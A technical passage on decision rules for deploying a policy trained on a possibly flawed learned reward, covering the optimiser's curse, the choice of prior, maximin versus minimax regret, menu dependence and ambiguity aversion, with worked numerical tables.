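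*Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes the idea of the proof, which is to approximate the decision by a finite game against an opponent and use the fact that optimal strategies in such games are mixtures. The opponent's mixture over states acts as a prior. Similarly, worst-case rules often match the Bayes choice for a least favourable prior.

So a developer who distrusts priors will often end up choosing as if they had one. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* makes the related argument that anyone who judges options by their minimum over several utility functions needs a reason to expect this to work, and could include that reason in a Bayesian average and weigh it against other possible gains. I find this convincing when the reason is a belief about which rewards are likely.

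 It has less force where the reason is that nobody can defend any particular probability, because there is then no belief to build in.

### The optimiser's curse

Averaging also matters for how far a developer should trust the estimated value of the option that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and with ten such options it averages 1.54.

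Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these figures and gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

(estimate of pick − value of pick) ≥ (estimate of pick − value of best) ≥ (estimate of best − value of best).

The first inequality holds because the best option is worth at least as much as the pick, and the second holds because the pick has the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so the last difference averages zero, and the first difference must therefore average zero or more.

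The curse weakens as the options' true values differ more, but more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. The curse also weakens when options share errors. If two equally good options always have the same error, choosing between them adds no bias.

A correct prior removes the curse. Unbiased estimates are right on average for given true values, but the developer knows the estimates, not the true values. They therefore need the average true value given the estimates, which is the posterior mean. The choice depends only on the estimates, which the posterior already takes into account, so choosing the highest posterior mean introduces no further bias.

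For example, suppose ten options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate has an error drawn from the same distribution. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but the option behind it is worth only 1.09 on average. The posterior mean is half of each estimate, so for this option it averages 1.09, which matches the true average.

In that example the correction lowers the forecast without changing the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. But for a learned reward, a bad estimate can easily cause a bad decision. The developer is comparing the new policy with the current system, whose value is fixed at 0, so an inflated estimate may be the only reason the new policy looks better.

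The correction can also change which option ranks first if some estimates are noisier than others. With the same prior, suppose answer A has an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25, and answer B has an estimate of 3 with error variance 4. Their posterior means are 1.6 and 0.6, so A is the better choice. This matters for learned rewards because strong optimisation tends to favour answers on which there is little data.

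Fresh data are another way to get an honest estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) traces the traditional winner's curse to using the same data to choose a policy and to evaluate it. If new people judge the chosen policy's answers, the choice doesn't inflate their ratings, and no prior is needed. But as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, correcting the evaluation doesn't help find a better policy if the chosen one turns out to be ineffective.

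A wrong prior brings back the winner's curse. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 but a developer assumes 2, they will multiply each estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and predict 1.74 for an option worth 1.09. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is arguably even more sensitive to the prior when people have selected the results. Their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

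### How much the prior matters

Suppose the developer can run independent tests on the learned reward. A sound reward always passes, and a flawed one fails each test with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, each passed test multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.9. Full use becomes the best choice once p falls below 2/11, or odds of 2 to 9.

| Prior probability of a flaw | Clean tests before limited use beats the current system | Clean tests before full use is best |
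|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 34 | 58 |

Two developers with priors of 0.5 and 0.9 will disagree about full use after 15 to 35 clean tests, but will agree after 36. Making the prior odds ten times worse adds only about 22 tests. So if tests are easy to run and can expose the flaw, the choice of prior affects the amount of testing needed more than the final decision. Weaker tests make the disagreement last longer. If each test exposes a flaw with probability 0.01, the two developers need 150 and 369 clean tests.

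If no test can expose the flaw, clean results leave the posterior equal to the prior. A developer who gives the flaw a prior probability of 0.5 will stay with limited use even after a million clean tests, and one who starts at 0.1 has no reason to test, because the results can't change the decision.

Real developers probably face a mixture of the two cases. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the reward is sound, a 25% chance that it has a flaw that tests can find, and a 25% chance that it has a flaw that they can't find. As clean tests accumulate, they rule out the detectable flaw but not the undetectable one, so the probability of a flaw falls towards 1/3. That is well above 2/11, so no amount of this testing would justify full use. For testing to be able to justify it, given a 50% chance that the reward is sound, the prior probability of an undetectable flaw would have to be below 1/9.

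*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a flaw that testing can't reveal. A designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and tests it in places with no lava. A reward that penalises lava and one that gives it no weight lead to the same behaviour there, so the designer can't learn from the trials which is right. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one and keeps both possibilities open. The robot then avoids lava because it also plans risk-aversely. Averaging alone would make it avoid lava only if the prior made lava bad on average. If the prior on lava's reward were symmetric around zero, the posterior mean would be zero, and the robot would have no reason to go round the lava.

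*Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) describes the same dependence on the prior in economists' decisions about treatments. Suppose perfect data show only that a treatment's average effect lies between −2 and 3. A uniform prior over that range has a mean of 0.5, which favours the treatment, while a prior concentrated near −2 has a negative mean, which favours withholding it.

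A prior can also exclude the true reward. Demski (2019) notes in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that strong Bayesian guarantees often assume that at least one hypothesis is true. If the true reward has a prior probability of zero, no amount of evidence from human comparisons can raise that probability.

### Replies to the problem of the prior

Sensitivity analysis means working out how much the prior could change without changing the decision. In the developer's table, people need only agree on whether p is below 2/11, between 2/11 and 3/4, or above 3/4. After 20 clean tests of the kind that expose a flaw with probability 0.1, full use is best for every prior below about 65%, up from 18% before testing. If everyone's prior is below 65%, their disagreement no longer affects the decision. With tests that can't expose the flaw, the limit stays at 18%. Sensitivity analysis would then show that the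 decision depends on the prior, but it wouldn't determine which prior to use.

Another reply is to use a standard prior that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over a bounded range of rewards when nothing else is known. But what counts as uniform depends on how one describes the possibilities. Dividing them into "sound" and "flawed" gives a flaw a probability of 1/2, while dividing them into "sound" and nine specific flaws gives it 9/10. In the testing example, the first division requires 15 clean tests and the second requires 36.

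Reference priors avoid this problem because they are chosen to maximize how much one expects to learn from the data. This works for quantities that the data can reveal. But if no test can expose a flaw, one expects to learn nothing about it under any prior, so the method gives no reason to prefer one probability of the flaw to another.

The remaining option is elicitation, or building a prior from what people know. Ramachandran and Amir suggest that if most states probably don't matter, a prior can concentrate each state's reward near zero, and if the task is to reach a goal, it can favour many low rewards and a few high ones. For adventure games, they used a prior in which similar situations tend to have related rewards, since whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure. Such knowledge can help where the data are uninformative. A designer who has never tested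 a robot near lava still knows that unfamiliar terrain is more likely to damage a robot than to help it.

It is much harder to elicit a believable probability that a large reward model has a serious flaw. Christensen and colleagues report that critics of Bayes decisions often complain of this difficulty even in ordinary policy problems. *AISC team report* adds that an agent optimising beyond the data must rely heavily on prior information about how reliable its learned reward is.

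If 12 of a developer's last 60 reward models turned out to be flawed, 20% is a reasonable starting point for the probability that the next one is flawed, as long as it resembles the others and the developer will use it in a similar way. However, that count includes only the flaws that somebody found. It leaves out flaws that neither tests nor users exposed, and the probability of such a flaw matters most once the tests have come back clean.

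## Maximin value and minimax regret

A developer who can't defend any value of p can leave it out of the decision. Abraham Wald, whose complete-class theorem supports the Bayes criterion, also proposed a rule for this case. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes Wald's 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, which calls the rule reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Wald compared procedures by their largest expected loss and chose the one for which it was smallest. In terms of value instead of loss, this is maximin value:

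choose the policy π with the highest (lowest J(π, r) over the possible rewards r).

Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951. As Giocoli recounts in *From Wald to Savage* (2011), the review measured the loss from an act by how far it fell short of the best act in the same state of the world, and presented the result as Wald's principle. That shortfall is regret, and decision theorists now treat minimax regret as a separate rule:

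choose the policy π with the lowest (highest Regret(π, r) over the possible rewards r).

The two rules give different answers in the developer's table:

| | Value if sound | Value if flawed | Lowest value | Regret if sound | Regret if flawed | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full use | 10 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Limited use | 6 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep the current system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

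Under maximin value, the developer keeps the current system because doing so can't lose anything. Under minimax regret, the developer chooses limited use because keeping the current system would forgo 10 units if the reward is sound. The developer would keep the current system under minimax regret only if limited use would lose more than 10 units under a flawed reward.

### Where zero lies

The table measures value relative to the current system, but this choice was arbitrary, and a developer could just as well measure from full use. Limited use would then be worth −4 if the reward is sound and 18 if it is flawed, and the current system −10 and 20. Full use would be worth 0 in both cases, giving it the highest minimum of the three options. Maximin would now recommend full use, although nothing about the decision has changed.

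The same thing happens with any baseline. The baseline scores 0 in every column, and a rival that does worse in even one column has a negative lowest value. Maximin value measured from the current system therefore rules out any change that might make things worse. Some people want that, but they should defend it as a preference for the current system, because it doesn't follow from caution alone.

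The choice of zero does not affect regret. If the developer measures each column from its own best entry, every value becomes the negative of its regret, and the two rules agree. Manski notes more generally that people sometimes confuse the rules, which are equivalent only in special cases, chiefly when the best achievable value is the same in every state.

### Randomising and the least favourable prior

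The developer can reduce maximum regret slightly below that of limited use by choosing at random between full and limited use. If the developer chooses full use with probability q, expected regret is 4(1 − q) if the reward is sound and 20q + 2(1 − q) if it is flawed. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 1/11, where both equal 40/11, or about 3.64. For a system with many users, giving full use to one user in eleven and limited use to the rest has the same average effect without a lottery, as long as each user's result depends only on the version they get. Randomising doesn't help under maximin value, since any chance of full or limited use makes the expected value negative if the reward is flawed.

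No mixture can have a maximum regret below 40/11. To see why, suppose the probability of a flaw is p = 2/11. The expected regret is then 20 × 2/11 = 40/11 for full use, 4 × 9/11 + 2 × 2/11 = 40/11 for limited use, and 90/11 for the current system. Any mixture of the three must average at least 40/11 under this prior, so its regret must be at least 40/11 in at least one column.

This is the least favourable prior, the one under which even the best response does worst. It is also the prior at which learning whether the reward is flawed would be most valuable. For maximin value, any p of 3/4 or more is least favourable, since the best achievable average is then 0. A developer who follows minimax regret therefore acts like a Bayesian who puts the probability of a flaw at about 18%, while one who follows maximin acts like a Bayesian who puts it at 75% or higher.

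The general result is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Wald later treated a statistical decision as a game of this kind against Nature, who chooses the state of the world. For a finite table in which the developer may randomise,

lowest possible worst-case regret = highest, over all priors, of the smallest expected regret.

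The left side is never smaller than the right, because an average can't exceed a maximum. Randomising makes the two sides equal. Without randomising, the left side for the developer's decision is 4 and the right side is still 3.64.

*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sequential decisions with infinitely many possible environments. The main conditions are that the environments form a compact set (closed and bounded, in the simplest cases) and that regret is bounded and varies continuously with the environment. A closed, bounded set of rewards over finitely many states and actions has these properties too, because a small change in the reward changes every policy's regret only slightly.

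Savage thought individuals could always form probabilities and so didn't need the rule, but Giocoli explains that he defended it for groups whose members disagree. Suppose one member of the developer's team puts p at 1% and another puts it at 99%. The first would expect a regret of 9.9 from keeping the current system, and the second would expect 19.8 from full use. Anyone would expect a regret of 40/11 from the mixture, whatever value they gave p, because its regret is the same in both columns.

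### Worst-case priors in reinforcement learning

A developer cannot guarantee this protection by adopting the least favourable prior and then optimising as a Bayesian would. At p = 2/11 a Bayesian is indifferent between full and limited use, and may choose full use, whose regret can reach 20. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, point out the same problem for systems that learn how an unknown environment responds to their actions. With a finite number of policies, the worst-case prior has at least two best responses, and the minimax policy must be a mixture of them.

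They use regret because an adversary that can choose any environment could minimise value by picking one where every reward is zero. Every policy would then do equally badly, so the result would give no guidance on how to act.

When there are finitely many environments, an algorithm can find the worst-case prior by elimination. It takes a prior near the centre of the remaining candidates, computes the best policy for that prior and calculates the policy's regret in each environment. Because expected regret is linear in the prior, these regrets determine which side of a cut through the current prior contains the worst-case prior, and the algorithm discards the other side. Each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. For larger problems, a different method alternates small improvements to the policy with small changes to the prior that make the policy do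 worse.

Their worst-case priors vary with the problem. For two slot machines with unknown success rates and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case prior was close to uniform. With more machines or a higher discount factor, it put less weight on extreme success rates. In tests with 16 possible environments, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. They could only approximate the solution for an infinite family of environments with five states and two actions. Across six test priors, the minimax policy was the most robust overall.

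These experiments use a known reward and an environment whose behaviour is uncertain. They show that the calculation is feasible and useful, but they do not test it on a learned reward. Other researchers minimise worst-case regret over training situations.

### Whether the rules learn from data

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because in some cases no amount of evidence can change the decision. For example, suppose the developer plans to run 100 tests, then choose full use if all are clean and keep the current system otherwise. This plan is worth 10 if the reward is sound. If the reward is flawed, the plan is worth about −0.0005, because a flawed reward fails each test with probability 0.1 and so has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing all 100. Keeping the current system whatever the tests show is worth 0 in both cases. Its worst case is better, so a developer using maximin would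 ignore the tests.

With a perfect test, the plan would be worth 10 or 0, so its maximin value would only equal that of ignoring the result. A developer can avoid this by applying maximin after the tests to the rewards that are still plausible. But the developer then has to decide how improbable a clean record must be under a flawed reward before ruling that reward out, which reintroduces probabilities.

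Minimax regret makes much better use of the same tests. The best plan keeps the current system after any failure and randomises between full and limited use after a clean record:

| Planned tests | Chance of full use after a clean record | Largest regret | Least favourable prior probability of a flaw |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9% | 3.64 | 18% |
| 10 | 32% | 2.71 | 39% |
| 20 | 61% | 1.57 | 65% |
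| 50 | 97% | 0.10 | 98% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.0005 | 99.99% |

If no test can expose the flaw, the developer stays in the top row no matter how many tests the reward passes. Minimax regret still gives an answer there, which is mostly limited use, whereas two Bayesians with different priors could disagree indefinitely.

The last column shows that a least favourable prior has little to do with belief. The prior probability of a flaw rises with the number of planned tests, so that a clean record always leaves the posterior probability at 2/11, but planning more tests is no reason to think a reward more likely to be flawed.

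Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, check minimax rules by updating the least favourable prior on the data and asking whether anyone could believe the result. In their example, 550 of 1,000 patients recover on one treatment and 99 of 100 on another. The minimax regret rule picks the treatment whose recoveries exceed half its group's size by the larger number. That excess is 50 for the first treatment and 49 for the second, so the rule picks the treatment with a 55% success rate over the one with 99%. Every least favourable prior assumes that the true success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, but the observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2.

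The example is less damaging than it looks, because the rule assumes that a fair coin assigned each patient to a treatment, and a fair coin would practically never split 1,100 patients into groups of 1,000 and 100. A bad choice after such a split adds almost nothing to the rule's average regret. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 patients, and found a non-negligible chance that the rule would reject a treatment that a standard significance test favoured, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1. So even if a plan comes with a guarantee when it is made, the developer may not want to follow it once the results are in.

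Minimax regret can also ignore data. Manski describes a result by Jörg Stoye about patients who differ in some continuous characteristic, such as age measured exactly. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the effect of treatment varies with that characteristic, the rule makes no use of the trial, because results for one patient place no limits on the effect for another. The same problem arises for a learned reward. If the true reward on a new prompt could take any value regardless of the rewards on similar prompts, judgements on those prompts can't reduce worst-case regret on the new one. They can help only if the analyst makes assumptions that link the prompts, and these assumptions play the role that a prior plays for a Bayesian.

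### What each rule assumes

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for decisions without probabilities by the conditions, or axioms, that each one satisfies. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, list the axioms that single out maximin in the version published in 1954:

- Ordering: the rule ranks all the options, with no circular preferences.
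- Symmetry: the labels on options and columns make no difference.
- Domination: an option that is better in every column ranks higher.
- Continuity: a strict preference survives a small enough change in the values.
- Column duplication: listing the same column twice changes nothing.
- Convexity: if two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either.
- Row adjunction: adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others.

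The first steps of the proof show that only an option's highest and lowest values can matter. Convexity then shows that the highest doesn't matter either, which leaves only the lowest. For example, two options worth (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) across three columns rank equally because they have the same highest and lowest values. A coin toss between them is worth (0, 5, 5) on average, and convexity makes it at least as good as either. A highest value of 5 is therefore no worse than one of 10, and repeating the argument brings the highest value down towards 0 without making the option worse.

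Column duplication requires that the answer not depend on whether the developer lists one flaw or nine, whereas it did with a uniform prior. Maximin value and minimax regret both meet this condition. Symmetry is harder to accept, because it doesn't allow the developer to treat the sound column as more likely than the flawed one. That suits a developer who has no idea which is more likely, but one who found flaws in 12 of the last 60 reward models has some evidence about it.

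Minimax regret satisfies the first six axioms but not row adjunction. It does satisfy a weaker version of row adjunction, which covers only new options that don't beat the best existing option in any column. It also satisfies an independence axiom that Herman Chernoff used in 1954. Suppose there is a fixed chance that the developer's choice won't matter and something else will happen instead, with a value that may differ between columns. Under the axiom, this possibility can't change the ranking of the options. In the table, this means that adding the same amount to every entry in a column can't change the ranking.

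Maximin violates this independence axiom, as the change of zero point showed. It is also the only rule that satisfies the first six axioms, row adjunction and a restricted form of independence. So no rule can satisfy the first six axioms, row adjunction and full independence. A developer who accepts the first six has to let either the zero point or the presence of extra options affect the decision. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, which is a good reason to prefer minimax regret. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) describes a similar obstacle. It lists eight desirable properties. None of the common criteria has all eight, although a refinement of minimax regret does in some decision problems.

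Puppe and Schlag's result weakens the case for maximin further. Symmetry applies between two columns only if the same values are possible in both. If every possible value in one column is below every possible value in another, a rule that ignores the lower column satisfies Milnor's axioms, as maximin does. The developer's table is a borderline case because no value in the flawed column is above 0 and none in the sound column is below 0. If no other values were possible, the axioms wouldn't require the developer to concentrate on the flawed column.

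### An option that nobody picks

Suppose a colleague suggests a fourth option, training on a rival reward that is good only if the first one is flawed. It is worth −30 if the first reward is sound and 12 if it is flawed. The best achievable value in the flawed column rises from 0 to 12, and so does every other option's regret there:

| | Regret if sound | Regret if flawed | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
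| Full use | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Limited use | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Keep the current system | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Train on the rival reward | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the developer doesn't randomise, minimax regret now favours the current system over limited use. Adding the rival reward changed this choice, even though the rival has the largest regret of any option and the values of the other two are the same as before. Limited use still does better than the current system by 6 if the reward is sound and worse by 2 if it is flawed. But both options now have their largest regret when the reward is flawed, so the difference of 6 no longer affects the choice.

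Randomising changes this example, because the best plan is then limited use with probability 4/5 and the colleague's rival reward with probability 1/5, for a largest regret of 11.2. The rival is now sometimes chosen, but an option that is never chosen can still change the best plan. If the rival is instead worth −100 or 3, the best plan never uses it, yet adding it changes that plan from 1/11 full use and 10/11 limited use to 7/8 limited use and 1/8 the current system.

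Chernoff considered this kind of menu dependence a very serious objection to minimax regret, because an undesirable option shouldn't influence the choice among the rest. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed a similar requirement, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats the violation of that requirement as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret as a rational criterion.

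Manski replies that Chernoff gave no argument beyond intuition, and that menu dependence matters only if it lowers welfare. When the minimax regret choice is unique, no other available option is at least as good in every state and better in some. This holds for the current system in the table with four options and for limited use in the table with three. Neither choice is therefore a plain mistake, but this doesn't explain why the presence of a rejected option should decide between them.

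Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the decision maker has no single trusted probability distribution. If the decision maker had only one prior, a new option would raise the expected regret of all the others by the same amount, if at all, so it couldn't change their ranking.

The effect also has limits. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that if an existing option is at least as good as a new one in every scenario, adding the new one can't change the decision unless the rule selects it. So adding a decoy that is plainly worse than an existing option can't shift the choice, a point that *Maximin Safety* (2015) also makes. The colleague's option has an effect only because it would be the best if the reward were flawed.

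For learned rewards, the practical danger is that the menu of policies isn't fixed. A developer can always think of another policy to train, and one who wants a particular answer could search for an additional policy that produces it. Including every conceivable policy doesn't solve this, because regret would then measure the distance from an ideal system that nobody knows how to build. The developer should list the policies the team could deploy before computing any regrets. In a planning problem, the menu is less open to dispute because it normally contains every policy the environment allows.

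### Computing minimax regret for an uncertain reward

Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to planning problems of this kind. They set limits on the reward for each action in each state, such as "between 2 and 5", and together these limits make the feasible set a polytope, a region with flat faces.

They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f, which record how often, after discounting, it takes each action in each state. Multiplying these by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's value, r · f. The problem is then to

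minimise δ, subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every policy g and every feasible reward r.

Here δ is the largest regret that f can have. For any fixed g and r the condition is linear in f, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even when it is large. But it has infinitely many conditions. Only the corners of the polytope matter, since regret is highest at a corner, but there are usually far too many corners to list. Regan and Boutilier therefore add conditions only as they need them:

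1. Solve the linear program, which they call the master problem, with the pairs of g and r found so far. This gives a policy f and a value of δ.
2. Let an adversary find the feasible reward r and the policy g that make the regret of f as large as possible.
3. If that regret is no larger than δ, stop. Otherwise add the new pair to the master problem and repeat.

The procedure takes two rounds on the developer's table. In the first, the master problem includes only the sound reward, and its solution is full use with δ = 0. The adversary then returns the flawed reward and the current system, which give a regret of 20. With that pair added, the solution is full use with probability 1/11 and limited use with probability 10/11, with δ = 40/11. The adversary finds no pair with a regret above 40/11, so the procedure stops.

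In the slow step, the adversary chooses a reward and a policy together. The product r · g makes this problem non-convex, so an ordinary search could stop at a reward that isn't the worst. Regan and Boutilier rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer program. For each action in each state, a binary variable records whether the adversary's policy takes that action, and linear constraints make the state's value equal to the value of the chosen action. The result is exact, but even a problem with 10 states and 5 actions needs 50 binary variables.

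Letting those variables take fractional values turns the step back into a linear program. The adversary still returns a feasible reward, but it may not be the worst one. In tests on random problems, this approximation changed the computed minimax regret by well under 10% on average. But it can only understate regret, so a developer who needs a guarantee should use the exact step at least once, on the policy they intend to deploy.

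Maximin is easier to compute, since it needs only a pair of linear programs, with no comparison against the best policy for each reward.

### Asking the user to reduce regret

If the minimax regret is too large to accept, the system can ask the user the yes-or-no questions described earlier, which Regan and Boutilier call bound queries. The threshold in each query is halfway between the current limits on a reward, so either answer halves the interval. To avoid asking for a number directly, the system can pose the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

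Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first is to pick the reward with the widest interval. The second, the current-solution strategy, is to multiply the width of each state-action pair's interval by how often the minimax policy or the adversary's policy takes that action in that state, and pick the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy ever collects doesn't contribute to the current worst case, however uncertain it is.

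They tested both on 20 random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards each. With the current-solution strategy, minimax regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 queries on average, or under two per reward, at which point the policy was provably optimal. The policy was already close to optimal under the true reward after fewer than 50 queries, and the remaining queries served mainly to prove that it was optimal. The final intervals still had 68% of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval cut the width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly, because many of the queries concerned rewards that hardly affected the decision.

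Policies chosen by maximin had much higher regret under the true reward than those chosen by minimax regret. More surprisingly, after the first few queries the minimax regret procedure also achieved higher worst-case values, even though maximin optimises worst-case value directly. The minimax regret queries removed more of the relevant uncertainty, which outweighed maximin's advantage.

A larger test, with 90 states and 10 actions, allocated computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It used the approximate adversary, and each computation took less than three seconds. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries. On average, these covered about 107 of the 900 state-action pairs, or 12%, while maximin's queries covered 68%. Covering few pairs matters in this task because each question about a server's utility requires a computationally intensive simulation.

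These problems are tiny by the standards of language models. Even among them, the exact method was practical only for the small ones, and it requires a separate reward for every action in every state. A language model has too many possible answers to a single prompt to list, so a developer would need a compact description of the feasible rewards to write down the master problem.

The method also assumes that users answer every query correctly. One wrong answer can exclude the true reward from the polytope, and the computed regret may then fall to zero for a policy that is far from optimal. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

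## Sets of priors and treatment choice under ambiguity

Maximin value and minimax regret leave p out of the decision, while the Bayes criterion requires a single figure for it. Many developers know something about p, but not enough to settle on one figure. If 12 of their last 60 reward models turned out to be flawed, they have good reason to doubt that p is 1% or 90%, but they couldn't defend 20% against a colleague who prefers 15%. They could still give a range, and economists have developed several decision rules that use one.

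### Ellsberg's urns

The case for ranges usually starts with two thought experiments that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes both. In the first, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

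No single probability distribution fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black is more probable than red, because yellow wins under either bet in that choice and so can't be a reason to prefer one. Anyone who makes both choices violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

People seem to make these choices because they prefer known odds. Red wins with probability 1/3, while black could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while "red or yellow" could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1. In the second experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mix. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

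### Judging options by the worst prior in a set

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave ambiguity aversion a formal rule in 1989, maxmin expected utility:

choose the option with the highest (lowest expected value over the priors in a set C).

This rule is the Bayes criterion when C contains one prior and maximin value when C contains every prior. For Ellsberg's urn, let C contain every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. Under the rule, the bet on red is worth $33 and the bet on black $0, while "black or yellow" is worth $67 and "red or yellow" $33. In both pairs, most people choose the bet with the higher value.

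The developer's table gives these lowest expected values:

| Range for p | Full use | Limited use | Keep the current system | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 0 | Full use |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0 | Limited use |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | −14.0 | −0.4 | 0 | Keep the current system |

Only the top of each range matters, because a flaw lowers the value of both full and limited use. The developer therefore acts like a Bayesian who sets p to the top of the range. The bottom would matter for an option that is useful only if the reward is flawed, such as the colleague's rival reward.

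The developer has to justify the range, just as they would a single prior, because the rule chooses full use when the top of the range is 0.18 and limited use when it is 0.19. Like maximin, the rule also depends on where zero is set. If the developer measures values from full use instead of the current system, the rule recommends full use for the first two ranges and limited use for the third. Minimising the largest expected regret over the range avoids this dependence. It favours full use for the first range and limited use for the other two, wherever zero is set.

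*Objective and Subjective Rationality* discusses maxmin alongside a rule by Truman Bewley, which ranks one option above another only if it is better under every prior in the set. When p ranges from 0.05 to 0.30, full and limited use are both better than the current system under every prior, but which of the two is better depends on the prior. When p ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, limited use is better than full use under every prior, but whether it is better than the current system depends on the prior. Bewley's rule thus separates the comparisons that the evidence supports from those that depend on an attitude to caution. The developer still needs some other way to choose between the two remaining options in each case.

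### A smoother rule

Maxmin gives all the weight to the worst prior, however implausible it is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a less extreme rule:

choose the option with the highest average, over the priors π, of φ(expected value under π).

The average weights each prior by μ, a second-order probability representing how plausible the decision maker finds that prior. The function φ is increasing. If it is a straight line, the rule is the Bayes criterion applied to the average prior. If it flattens out at higher values, the decision maker dislikes options whose expected value depends heavily on which prior is right.

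Suppose a developer thinks that p is either 0.05 or 0.30, with equal probability. Full use has an expected value of 8.5 if p is 0.05 and 1.0 if p is 0.30, while limited use has expected values of 5.6 and 3.6. The averages are 4.75 for full use and 4.60 for limited use. With φ(x) = −exp(−0.1x), full use is as good as a guaranteed 4.06 and limited use is as good as a guaranteed 4.55, so a mild dislike of ambiguity reverses the choice. If p is either 0.2 or 0.8, the same φ still favours limited use, but maxmin keeps the current system. The smooth rule would also keep the current system only if the developer raised the 0.1 in φ to about 1.7 or more.

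This rule has the advantage of separating the amount of ambiguity, which μ describes, from how much the decision maker minds it, which φ describes. Two people who agree on the evidence can then see that they differ only in caution. But the rule requires probabilities of probabilities, and a developer who can't defend a value of p may find μ no easier to defend.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth rule from axioms and study the case where the decision maker believes that data could reveal the correct prior. That belief is reasonable for the share of a developer's reward models that fail a given test, but not for a flaw that no test can expose.

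Larry Epstein argued against the smooth ambiguity model in 2010 with new Ellsberg-style experiments. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the model handles these experiments naturally and in some respects better than maxmin does.

### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) argued that Ellsberg's choices are errors, and that theories that treat them as rational lead to behaviour most economists would find absurd. The working-paper version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), shows this by adding a second step to the urn problem.

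Before the draw, an ambiguity-averse person prefers "black or yellow", worth $67, to "red or yellow", worth $33. Suppose the person will learn if the ball isn't yellow and may then choose again between red and black. Updating every prior in the set on that news puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 1 and that of black between 0 and 2/3. The person switches to red, because that bet is worth at least $33 and the bet on black may be worth nothing. Before the draw, planning to switch is equivalent to holding "red or yellow", so anyone who foresees the switch would pay up to $33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

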